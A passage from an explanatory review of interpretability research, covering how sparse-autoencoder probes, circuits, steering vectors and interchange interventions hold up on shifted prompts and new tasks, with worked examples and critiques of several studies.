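The researchers took their 4,046 training prompts from one harmful and one harmless dataset. They disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks and made others innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the text contains. They took the 3,850 test prompts from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different innocuous requests, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals.

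The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on the shifted data. Single sparse autoencoder (SAE) features could not fit the training set. Probes with about 20 features fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the shifted data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap to the dense probe.

A further test suggests that the dictionary itself loses information that matters mainly when the prompts change. The team trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. This lowered AUROC by 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 on the shifted data.

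Before training, the team had used SAE features to find formatting differences between its datasets, such as the question marks, and removed them. This complicates the comparison because the dense probe also benefited from the cleaning. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in their own data with ordinary probes, so the cleaning may not have required SAEs.

Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, objected in a comment that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not how good the features are. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not make sparse probes generalise better, and that a fairer test would let someone who understands the features decide which to keep. Neel Nanda, one of the post's writers, replied that such a large gap still implies that the SAEs failed to find the right concepts. Kantamneni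 and colleagues' pruning was a small version of the test Marks prefers, and it helped little. But it covered only three tasks and relied on automatic descriptions, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that most evaluations may underrate SAEs because they used clean labels and little distribution shift. This is fair for many benchmarks but not for the results above, where the SAE probes fell further behind once the data shifted.

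### New combinations of familiar concepts

A feature may also fail because concepts that appeared only separately in the training data appear together in the test. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three concepts, two of which are active at a time. The training data pairs concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3. Concepts 1 and 3 appear together only in the test, where the task is to tell whether concept 1 is stronger than 0.5.

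The difficulty arises because models represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Suppose three concepts share a plane and point along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A probe along (1, 0.58) gives 1 for concept 1, about 0 for concept 2 and about −1 for concept 3, so concept 3 lowers the reading for concept 1 when both are present.

| Active concepts | Strengths | Probe's score | Concept 1 above 0.5? |
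|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (seen) | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.9 | yes, and the probe is right |
| 2 and 3 (seen) | 0.9 and 0.8 | −0.8 | no, and the probe is right |
| 1 and 3 (new) | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.1 | yes, but the probe says no |

The probe makes no mistakes in training because concept 3 is never present to cancel concept 1. On the new pair, if both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it detects only a quarter of the cases in which concept 1 is above 0.5. An SAE feature that reads the same direction would be labeled "concept 1" based on the training data and would fail in the same way on the new pair.

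We can still recover the concepts from the third activation if we know the three directions. The only way to build that activation from two of the directions, with positive strengths, is 0.9 of concept 1 and 0.8 of concept 3. Barin-Pacela and colleagues searched for such a combination separately for every input. With the true directions, the search was about 97% accurate on unseen combinations, even with 10,000 concepts.

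An SAE replaces the search with a fixed encoder that calculates all the features in one pass. The directions the SAE learned were wrong, so recovery barely improved when the team kept its dictionary and replaced only the encoder with the search. Parts of the paper nevertheless blame the encoder. An older method of learning the dictionary beat linear probes on new combinations, 0.92 to 0.83, when there were no more than 500 concepts. With 5,000 concepts, that method's directions were mostly wrong too.

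These results all come from synthetic data. The team also ran the older method on Gemma-2-2B, where it averaged 95.8% over eight text-classification datasets, compared with 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for an SAE. Those tests withheld no combinations, and no public benchmark does. Researchers could build a benchmark from four conditions, as Bernardi and colleagues did with monkeys, and hold one out for testing.

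Lim and colleagues also trace failures under shift to the dictionary, but their correction wouldn't make a feature's name accurate on new data. It changes what each feature adds to the reconstruction. In GPT-2, on a prompt that leads to the word "American", it changed the combined effect of three features on nationality words, relative to control words, from slightly negative (−0.55) to positive (+1.39). But the correction leaves the encoder alone, so every input still activates the same features, and a living-room feature that doesn't activate on French still wouldn't.

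### Groups of features for parts of speech

A group of features may also represent a concept together, in which case the whole group needs testing. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) looked for groups in Llama-3-8B that correspond to 17 word classes, including nouns, verbs and punctuation. For each class, they trained a classifier on the SAE features and ranked the features by weight. They then kept only as many top-ranked features as it took for 95% of the words in the class to activate at least one. The groups contain 498 features in all, and 12% of these belong to more than one group.

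On held-out text from the same corpus, most groups still fired on at least 95% of the words in their class. This shows stability, but an "at least one" rule makes that easy to achieve, since a group that fires on every word would score 100%. Bondielli and colleagues therefore also measured distinctiveness, which is the firing rate of a class's own group on that class's words, divided by the sum of all 17 groups' rates on the same words. It is 1 if only the right group fires and 0.06 if all fire equally. The average was 0.27, so roughly three or four groups fire on a typical word.

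Short test sentences such as "There is a dog" showed the same pattern. The groups detected 94% of the word classes present, but only 19% of their detections were correct. Some of the false detections came from features that fire on the first word of any sentence. When the team put another word in front, these features fired on that word instead.

The 498 features together identify a word's class with 89% accuracy on held-out text, compared with 23% for random features. A classifier on the full set of SAE features reaches 88%, but so does one on the model's input embeddings, which are the same for a word in every sentence. Much of the accuracy may therefore come from the word itself rather than its role in the sentence. Bondielli and colleagues argue against simple memorisation, because accuracy falls to 54% on a control task with random labels. But embeddings can already group similar words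 together, so this control doesn't rule out that the accuracy comes from the word itself. A stricter test would use words such as "drink", which can be a noun or a verb. The verb and noun groups do overlap on such words.

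## Testing circuits on new wordings and other tasks

Probes and SAE features read a property at one place in a model, whereas a circuit is meant to explain a whole task. A circuit may be too narrow, working only for the wording on which researchers found it. At the other extreme, it may consist mostly of parts that the model needs for any task, in which case it explains little about the task being studied.

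### Finding and scoring a circuit

A standard example is naming the indirect object. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a model should continue with "Mary". Researchers pair this prompt with a corrupted one that removes the clue, for instance by replacing the second "John" with "Paul" so that no name occurs twice. They measure the model's behaviour by its logit difference, its raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

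To test one connection directly, they run the model on the original prompt but replace what the connection carries with what it carries on the corrupted prompt. If the logit difference falls, the connection matters. This takes a separate run for every connection, and there are about 32,000 of them in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and about a million in a model with 8 billion parameters. Attribution methods therefore estimate all the effects from a few runs:

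estimated effect = (a′ − a) · g

Here a is the activation on the original prompt, a′ is the activation on the corrupted one, and g is the gradient, which is how much the logit difference changes per unit of activation. If a connection carries 2.0 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and g is 0.4, then corrupting it should change the logit difference by (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.4 = −0.6. The gradient can be close to zero at the original prompt even for an important component, so a common variant called EAP-IG averages it over several points between the two prompts. Researchers then average each connection's scores over the dataset and keep the highest-ranked connections, often the top 5%.

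The next step is to check how much of the model's behaviour the circuit preserves. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, calculate faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the average logit difference, G is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit corrupted, and ∅ is the model with everything corrupted. If these give 3.2 for the full model, 2.6 for the circuit and 0.2 for the empty circuit, faithfulness is 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8. The score can fall below 0, and it exceeds 1 if the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

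Researchers usually calculate it on new prompts built from the same template. This is a random split, and it has the same limits here as it does for probes.

### New wordings of one task

Wang and colleagues found the best-known circuit for this task in GPT-2 small in 2022. They described it as three steps: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on prompts where this procedure should fail because both names are repeated. In the simpler kind of prompt, a statement that Mary was happy comes before the mention of John's gift. They define faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

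| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness | Faithfulness of extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | – |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.79 |

The full model is less accurate on the new prompts, though it still ranks "Mary" above "John" about 89% of the time when each name occurs twice. The circuit makes almost no errors. A circuit that does much better than the model is a poor explanation of it, so accuracy alone can't establish that the circuit generalises.

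Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the scoring procedure. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repeated names receive input only from the second "John", because no other name was repeated in the original prompts. Scoring the circuit disables every other path, including those that would carry information about the repeated "Mary". The procedure therefore effectively marks "John" as the name to discard.

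They then looked for the circuits the model does use on these prompts. Restoring the paths from the repeated "Mary" added 10 connections to the original 110, or 20 when the name occurs three times, and brought faithfulness back below 1. The new circuits contain all 26 nodes of the old one, and 92% and 85% of their connections come from it. These percentages are high partly because the team built the new circuits by adding to the old one. A separate search through the model's attention heads is better evidence of the overlap, and it found no important new heads. So the heads carried over to the new prompts, but the exact circuit Wang and colleagues described did not.

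Rai and colleagues ran the test on a much larger scale. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, each variant with 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it, and used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks were naming the indirect object, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model reads which item is in which box (say, a key in box D and a rose in box C) and must then name the item in one of the boxes. The researchers left out combinations of task and model where the model did badly. They compared only pairs of variants that differed in a single respect, such as word order, the number of items, or the use of names instead of letters.

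For a circuit found on variant i and tested on variant j, the loss is

Δ(i→j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

where C_i is the circuit found on variant i and D_j is variant j's test set. The transferred circuit thus competes with the circuit found on the target itself, which allows for the possibility that no circuit does well there. A transfer fails if the loss is larger than a noise floor. To set that floor, the team resampled a variant's test prompts twice, noted how far apart the two faithfulness scores were, and repeated this 2,000 times. The floor is the difference that 95% of the repeats stayed under, and each pair of variants uses the larger of its two floors.

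| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer in both directions. The most striking loss is in entity binding on Qwen, where eight variants list the same kind of items and differ only in which position the question asks about. On questions about the eighth item, the circuit found on those questions scores 0.93, while the one found on first-item questions scores 0.27. (The paper's text describes this as the first-item circuit falling from 0.93 on its own prompts, but the full results give it 0.80 there.) Transfer weakens steadily as the two positions get further apart. In the other direction, the eighth-item circuit scores 1.22 on first-item questions,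 so this pair counts as transferring in only one direction.

Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs that fail both ways as the best evidence that one task can involve different mechanisms. Replacing names with letters, as in "Person X gave a drink to Person", produces failures both ways in all three models. The failures vary a lot in size. One entity-binding circuit loses 54 points, while another pair qualifies with a loss of 5.9 points against a floor of 5.3.

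The one-way results are hard to interpret because one circuit might include everything the other variant needs, or the search might have found a bad circuit for one of the variants. On Qwen, the circuit found on lists of three items scores only 0.41 on new lists of three, while the circuits for every other list length score at least 0.82 on them. All six pairs that involve this circuit therefore count as one-way, but they provide little evidence about mechanisms.

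The rule also counts only shortfalls. Qwen's circuit for lists of eight items scores 1.98 on lists of two, where the native circuit scores 1.11, and the rule counts this as a successful transfer. Given what Nainani and colleagues found, a score nearly twice the full model's should count as a warning. A stricter rule would measure distance from 1 in either direction and would probably pass fewer than 43 pairs.

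On the other hand, the noise floor may be too low, which would produce too many failures. It accounts for the choice of test prompts but not the choice of prompts used to find the circuit, which also affects which connections the circuit contains. The overlap between two circuits is usually measured by the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Circuits found on two halves of the same variant have an overlap of only 0.58, compared with 0.026 for random sets of connections. Repeating the search on fresh prompts from the same variant would show how much faithfulness varies when the task stays the same.

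The overall figure also depends on the mix of tasks, because 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transfer in both directions, 16 in one direction and 4 in neither.

Measuring the overlap between circuits can't replace the transfer test. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Two circuits can share half of their connections and still differ in those a variant depends on.

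### One faithful circuit, two mechanisms

A researcher who wants a general circuit might put all the variants into one dataset and search once. Rai and colleagues show why this can mislead by mixing two tasks on purpose. They replaced half of the addition prompts with entity-binding prompts, kept the total at 600, and again took the top 5% of connections. These are the faithfulness scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

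| Circuit found on | Tested on addition | Tested on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's circuit works for the other task, so the model evidently handles them differently. Yet the circuit from the mixed data is at least as faithful to each task as that task's own circuit. The team tested ten combinations of model and task pair with EAP-IG. In three, the mixed circuit matched or beat both dedicated circuits. In the other seven, it was less faithful than the dedicated circuit on at least one task, by at most 0.22. No mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either task.

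Averaging the attribution scores explains how this can happen. Suppose there are four connections, and the circuit may keep three of them.

| Connection | Score on task A | Score on task B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Connection 1 matters only for task A and connection 2 only for task B. Averaging halves their scores, but they still rank above connection 4, so the circuit keeps both. When we test the circuit on task A, it has every connection that task needs. Connection 2 is superfluous there, but superfluous connections don't lower faithfulness the way missing ones do. A circuit can therefore score high on pooled data even if it contains a separate mechanism for each task, much as a pooled probe can add up unrelated directions.

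The composition of the mixed circuit fits this account. Of its connections, 28% occur in both tasks' own circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The size limit does little to prevent such a mixture, since 5% of a million connections is still 50,000.

A task variant that makes up a modest share of a dataset can still add its own mechanism to the circuit found on that dataset, without anyone noticing. In GPT-2 small, one circuit was found on a mixture of 30% indirect-object prompts and 70% sequence-completion prompts. It was 88% as faithful to the indirect-object task as a circuit dedicated to that task.

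The result depends on the attribution method. Two of nine pairs didn't show the effect with a cruder method that uses a single gradient. In one of these, addition and entity binding on Llama, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so the search had in effect found a circuit for addition alone. Rai and colleagues therefore say that mixing of mechanisms can happen, not that it always does.

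Researchers who know the variants can find a circuit on each one and test it on the others. Otherwise, they can group the prompts by their attribution scores before searching for circuits. Rai and colleagues tried this with a standard clustering method, which cleanly separated prompts from different tasks. For the seven pairs that fail in both directions, it also put the two variants into different groups. In four of those pairs, the groups' circuits each covered a different variant, while random groups showed a boundary in two of the seven. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The team also gave the method the number of variants, which a researcher with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know.

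### When different tasks use the same components

A circuit is more useful if the model also uses it for other tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) looks for such reuse in GPT-2 Medium by comparing naming the indirect object with a task about coloured objects. In the second task, the prompt might describe a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask for the colour of the pencil. The prompts for the two tasks have little in common, but both tasks require the model to pick one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

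The two tasks have 32 most important attention heads between them, and 25 of these (78%) are important for both. The shared heads detect repeated words and copy the chosen word to the output. The tasks differ mainly in how the model chooses that word. In the indirect-object task, three "inhibition" heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, and a fourth head lowers that name's score directly. In the colour task, three other heads pass on which object the question is about.

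GPT-2 Medium answers only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, and when it is wrong, it always gives one of the other two colours. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the four unused heads to attend to the two wrong colours, as they would attend to the repeated name in the other task. Accuracy rose to 93.7%. This alone is not very impressive, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide where the heads should attend. The effect on the copying heads is more informative. When the researchers changed only the inhibition heads, the copying heads attended less to the wrong colours, by 8.7 percentage points on average, as expected from the indirect-object circuit. This suggests that at least the link between the two kinds of head works in both tasks.

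The 78% is harder to interpret by itself, because we need to know how many heads any two tasks would share. Merullo and colleagues say that the circuit for one unrelated task, judging whether one number is greater than another, has essentially no overlap with the circuit for indirect objects. But that comparison was informal and used circuits from GPT-2 small.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) made the comparison systematically, using five models with up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, naming the indirect object, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. They did everything at two levels of detail. At the coarse level, the units are attention heads and the MLP blocks between them. At the fine level, the units are the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks, and there are 300 to 1,000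 times as many of these as there are coarse units.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consists of the units that occur in at least half of these sets. They then calculated four quantities:

- Reuse is the share of a single prompt's set that belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over prompts. If a prompt has 20 units and 17 of them are in the task's circuit, reuse for that prompt is 85%.
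- Necessity compares disabling the circuit with disabling an equally large random set of other units of the same types. It is the extra loss of accuracy, divided by the intact model's accuracy.
- The specificity gap is the loss of accuracy from disabling a task's own circuit minus the average loss from disabling each of the other five tasks' circuits.
- Overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, now calculated on units instead of connections.

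Suppose disabling the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 80 points, disabling a random set lowers it by 20, and disabling the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 78 on average. The circuit looks essential compared with the random set, but its specificity gap is only 2 points. The results for components were close to this. The table gives averages over models and tasks, except for reuse, where it gives medians. RelP (relevance patching) is a second attribution method that computes the gradient differently.

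| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

With EAP-IG, disabling another task's circuit damages a task almost as much as disabling its own. The component circuits of different tasks have an average overlap of 0.56, and much of this comes from MLP blocks. The addition circuit contains 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and all 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. Disabling nearly every MLP block would damage any task, so a small specificity gap is unsurprising. The random control also isn't a useful comparison, because in Gemma only two MLP blocks are left to draw from. The necessity of 0.56 is therefore probably too high.

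RelP's component circuits contain fewer MLP blocks, but they are barely more necessary than random sets. The gap averages 5.4 points and comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it is 13 to 14 points each. In the other three models, it is within about a point of zero.

Disabling the neurons in a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task far more than disabling those in another task's circuit. The circuits of different tasks hardly overlap, except for those of the two sets of science questions, which come from the same benchmark. But only about 4% of the neurons that matter for a given prompt belong to the task's circuit, so the circuit describes very little of what the model does on any one prompt.

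Indirect objects are an exception, since disabling the shared neurons leaves accuracy on that task unchanged. In a version of the experiment that used SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, disabling the 256 features that most indirect-object prompts share left accuracy at 100%, but disabling each prompt's own top features sharply lowered the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features for choosing the name differ from prompt to prompt, which may explain the neuron result too. If they are right, a researcher who kept only the components that recur across a templated dataset would find a circuit for the template.

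SAE features were otherwise similar to neurons in this model. Their average reuse was 17%, compared with 9% for neurons, and their specificity was almost the same. The main results also held when the team replaced each unit's activation with an average value instead of zero.

Part of a component circuit might still be specific to its task. To check, Li and Subramani kept only the components that occur for every prompt of a task, then split each pair of circuits into the components they share and those exclusive to each. Disabling the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, disabling the exclusive components reduced accuracy on other tasks nearly as much as on the task itself, or more.

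### Unrelated tasks as controls

These results don't refute the finding for GPT-2 Medium. Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads, so MLP blocks can't have inflated their 78%, and they checked what the heads do. But heads can be general-purpose too. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks share 17 components, including three heads, one of which mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text. To interpret the 78%, we'd need to know how much each circuit overlaps with the circuits for several unrelated tasks in GPT-2 Medium, found by the same procedure.

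In general, overlap between two tasks supports a shared mechanism only if it clearly exceeds the overlap with tasks that shouldn't share one. A random set of components is too weak a control because it will usually miss the parts that every task needs. The unrelated tasks also have to go through the same attribution method, with the same units and circuit size. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task have an average overlap of only 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks, so using a different method for each task could make two similar tasks look unrelated. An upper reference also helps, such as the 0.58 overlap that Rai and colleagues found between circuits for two halves of one dataset. An unrelated-task overlap of 0.56 and a same-task overlap of 0.58 would leave no room to detect a shared mechanism. Those two figures come from different studies that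 used different units, so each study needs to measure both overlaps itself.

Results can also depend on whether a test removes a circuit or keeps only the circuit. When Rai and colleagues kept one task's circuit and corrupted everything else, faithfulness on a different task was below 0.30 in 13 of 20 cases, which suggests that circuits are quite specific. When Li and Subramani removed one task's circuit, performance on other tasks fell about as much. Both findings would make sense if circuits consist of general machinery plus some connections that only one task needs. Removing the machinery would then damage every task, but keeping one task's circuit wouldn't be enough for another task because the connections specific to that other task would be missing. The studies also differ in models, tasks and units, so this is only one possible explanation. Running both tests on the same circuits would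 test it.

### Predicting accuracy from circuits

If a model really applies one mechanism to many variants of a task, it should also be reliable across them. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tests this idea without choosing a cut-off for which connections belong to the circuit. Each connection e gets a score

c(e) = average of [ L(model without e) − L(full model) ]

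where L measures performance. Sun calls the full list of scores a soft circuit. To compare two subtasks, he ranks the connections by score in each and calculates the correlation between the rankings. A model is stable on a task if this correlation is high on average across subtasks.

The main example is addition in Gemma-2-2B, split into 64 subtasks by the number of digits, from one to eight, in each of the two numbers. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the soft circuits fall into about five families, including one for sums where the first number is longer and one for sums where the second is longer. Accuracy is more than 20 points higher on some subtasks with the longer number first than on their mirror images, though a model that applied the rule a + b = b + a could treat the two alike. The number of families depends heavily on the threshold, since there is a single family at 0.4 and 80%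 of all families appear between 0.58 and 0.79. A map of the soft circuits that uses no threshold showed similar groups.

In a second example, phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, evaluates Boolean expressions. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not" can't change the expression's value, but doing so changed the model's soft circuit and lowered accuracy by 40%. Adding parentheses to expressions with both "not" and "and" can change the value. The soft circuit changed there too, but accuracy stayed about the same. So a change in the circuit predicts failure only if we already know that the two subtasks require the same computation. Sun says this too, and the examples are better read as explaining known weaknesses than as predicting new ones.

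The third example is weaker evidence of generality. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, made the soft circuits of two larger models more similar across five random parts of a dataset about sport. But random parts don't differ systematically, so the comparison measures sampling noise, as Sun partly acknowledges.

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (September 2026) came closer to a real prediction in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 models the same 2,000 problems in numerals ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each format, they identified the circuit as the 1% of neurons with the highest attribution scores. The scores are based on the model's own answers instead of the correct ones, so the method also works in formats where the model is mostly wrong.

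| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with numeral circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Two random sets of 1% of the neurons would have an overlap of about 0.005, so even the Italian circuits share far more neurons with the numeral circuits than expected by chance. Models also do better on formats with more overlap, and within English and Spanish, models with more overlap do better. However, thirteen models from six families is a small sample, and a generally stronger model might have both more overlap and higher accuracy.

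The per-problem results avoid that difficulty because they compare problems within one model. For each problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the neurons in the numeral circuit. This sum was significantly higher for correctly solved problems in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. Its median correlations with correctness were 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29, respectively. When the sum was low, indicating little use of the circuit, the models almost never got the answer right, but when it was high they still often got it wrong.

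On Llama-3.1-8B, the team compared the sum with four other predictors, and the sum did at least as well as two probes trained to recognise correct answers on numeral problems. In English, it accounted for 11.0% of the variation in correctness, about as much as the model's uncertainty about the next token (11.9%). It accounted for less than uncertainty did in Spanish (5.3% against 20.4%) and Italian (6.0% against 11.1%). For flagging wrong answers alone, the model's uncertainty works better and is easier to compute, but the circuit adds some information in all three languages.

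Circuits found on numeral problems that the models can't solve didn't predict success in the other formats, which suggests that the numeral circuit has to work for the prediction to hold. But none of the four rival predictors was the circuit of an unrelated task, so we don't know how much of the prediction is specific to arithmetic. General-purpose parts are less of a concern here than in circuits made of whole components, because these circuits consist of neurons, and Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits for unrelated tasks hardly overlap. Repeating the analysis with the neurons for an unrelated task, such as completing a sequence, would settle the question.

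## Testing steering vectors and causal subspaces on new tasks

Most of the tests of probes and features compute a score from the activations on new data. Researchers can also change a structure while the model works on a held-out task and check whether the output changes as predicted. A predicted change is stronger evidence of generality than a good score, because a probe can transfer by reading information that the model doesn't use, as Sharma and colleagues' probes for bracket depth seemed to do. If changing the structure changes the answers, the structure is at least connected to the output on the new task. A shortcut in the wording can't fully explain the change, because the prompt stays the same.

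An intervention may push activations to values they never normally take. A random change of the same size may also flip some answers, so interventions need random baselines, just as probes need baselines that use only the text. Different directions can also have similar effects. Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text moved answers about Spanish vocabulary almost as far as their truth direction did. Even a clear effect shows only that changing the structure is enough to change the output. The model may not normally rely on that structure.

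### Steering vectors under new prompts

The usual recipe for a steering vector starts with questions that have two possible answers, one of which shows the target behaviour. Researchers append each answer in turn, record the activation at the answer token and subtract:

v = average over questions of [ h(question, matching answer) − h(question, other answer) ]

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, 2024) tested steering vectors on 40 datasets, most of them about a chatbot's personality or attitudes, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They added each vector at one layer with strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, they measured the model's raw score for the answer matching the behaviour the vector was meant to promote, minus its score for the other answer. They fitted a line to the average differences and called its slope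 steerability. For example, if the average difference is −1 at strength −1, 0.5 at strength 0 and 2 at strength 1, steerability is 1.5.

To shift the distribution, they added an instruction to show more or less of the behaviour, in either the system prompt or the user's message. They tested four shifts:

- from plain prompts to user messages that encourage the behaviour
- from plain prompts to user messages that discourage it
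- from an encouraging system prompt to a discouraging user message
- from a discouraging system prompt to an encouraging user message

The questions still came from the same dataset, so these were new wordings rather than new tasks.

Across datasets, steerability under the original and the new prompts had a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen, so behaviours that were easier to steer under the original prompts were usually easier to steer under the new ones too. On average, the vectors had a weaker effect under the new prompts, especially for Qwen. The rank correlation doesn't measure this loss, since it would be 1 even if every vector lost half its effect.

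A better measure of the loss is the vector's steerability under the new prompts divided by that of a vector fitted on those prompts. This ratio tended to be higher when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both sets of prompts, though the relation was weak (correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between the difference in behaviour and the ratio). This is inconvenient because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

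Steerability was also similar across the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.769 under the original prompts and 0.586 under the new ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Two chat models are a small sample for that conclusion, and the correlations are far enough below 1 that the model may matter too.

The averages also hide many failures. In several datasets, the vector moved almost half of the examples away from the intended behaviour. Part of the variation came from the answer labels. A vector might work better when the answer matching the behaviour was "B" than when it was "A", even though the labels were balanced in the training data. Balancing a cue therefore doesn't guarantee that a vector will work equally well with and without it.

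*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on how closely the individual differences agree in direction. Suppose two questions give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), but each has a similarity of only 0.32 with it, so the average represents neither question well. Across 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat, those with higher agreement had larger effects and fewer reversals. About a third of all examples moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% by dataset.

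The same study built vectors from the same examples in seven prompt formats. The vectors steered about equally well, but the cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain this, since vectors built from different samples in the same format had similarities above 0.99 when the samples had at least a few hundred examples. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a vector is the one direction the model uses for a behaviour.

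Neither study applied a vector to a different task. Researchers have applied truth directions from one dataset to another. Marks and Tegmark found a large effect, while Ying and colleagues found much smaller effects in their test of general and specific directions.

### Swapping part of an activation

A steering vector pushes every activation the same way. An interchange intervention instead copies a particular value from one prompt into another. An example from a study of months, described below, works like this:

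1. Run the model on "six months after October" and save the activation at a chosen layer and token.
2. Run it on "two months after April" up to the same place.
3. Replace the part of the activation that supposedly holds the starting month with the same part from the first run.
4. Let the model finish.

If that part holds the starting month and nothing else, the answer should change from June to December, which is two months after October. The other prompt's original answer is April, so copying it can't produce December. Interchange accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the model gives the predicted output.

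Researchers rarely know in advance which part to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns it. DAS rotates the axes of activation space, swaps the first few coordinates between the two runs and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation until the outputs match the predictions, while the model's own weights stay fixed. If the columns of R are the k directions to swap, and h and h′ are the activations on the original and the other prompt, the new activation is

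h_new = h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

For example, suppose the subspace is the single direction (0.6, 0.8), with h = (1, 2) and h′ = (4, 3). The activations lie 2.2 and 4.8 along this direction. The swap moves h by the difference, 2.6, along the direction to (2.56, 4.08). This point lies 4.8 along the direction, like h′, and the component of h perpendicular to the direction is unchanged. To test the subspace on a held-out task, researchers freeze R and make the same kind of swap there.

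### How a swap can succeed without finding the mechanism

DAS trains on the outputs that the hypothesis predicts, so a flexible enough search may create the predicted behaviour instead of finding how the model produces it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved an extreme version of this. If the search can use any reversible function instead of a rotation, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task. Roughly, the activations contain all the information about the input, so the function can map each input to an activation that leads to the required output.

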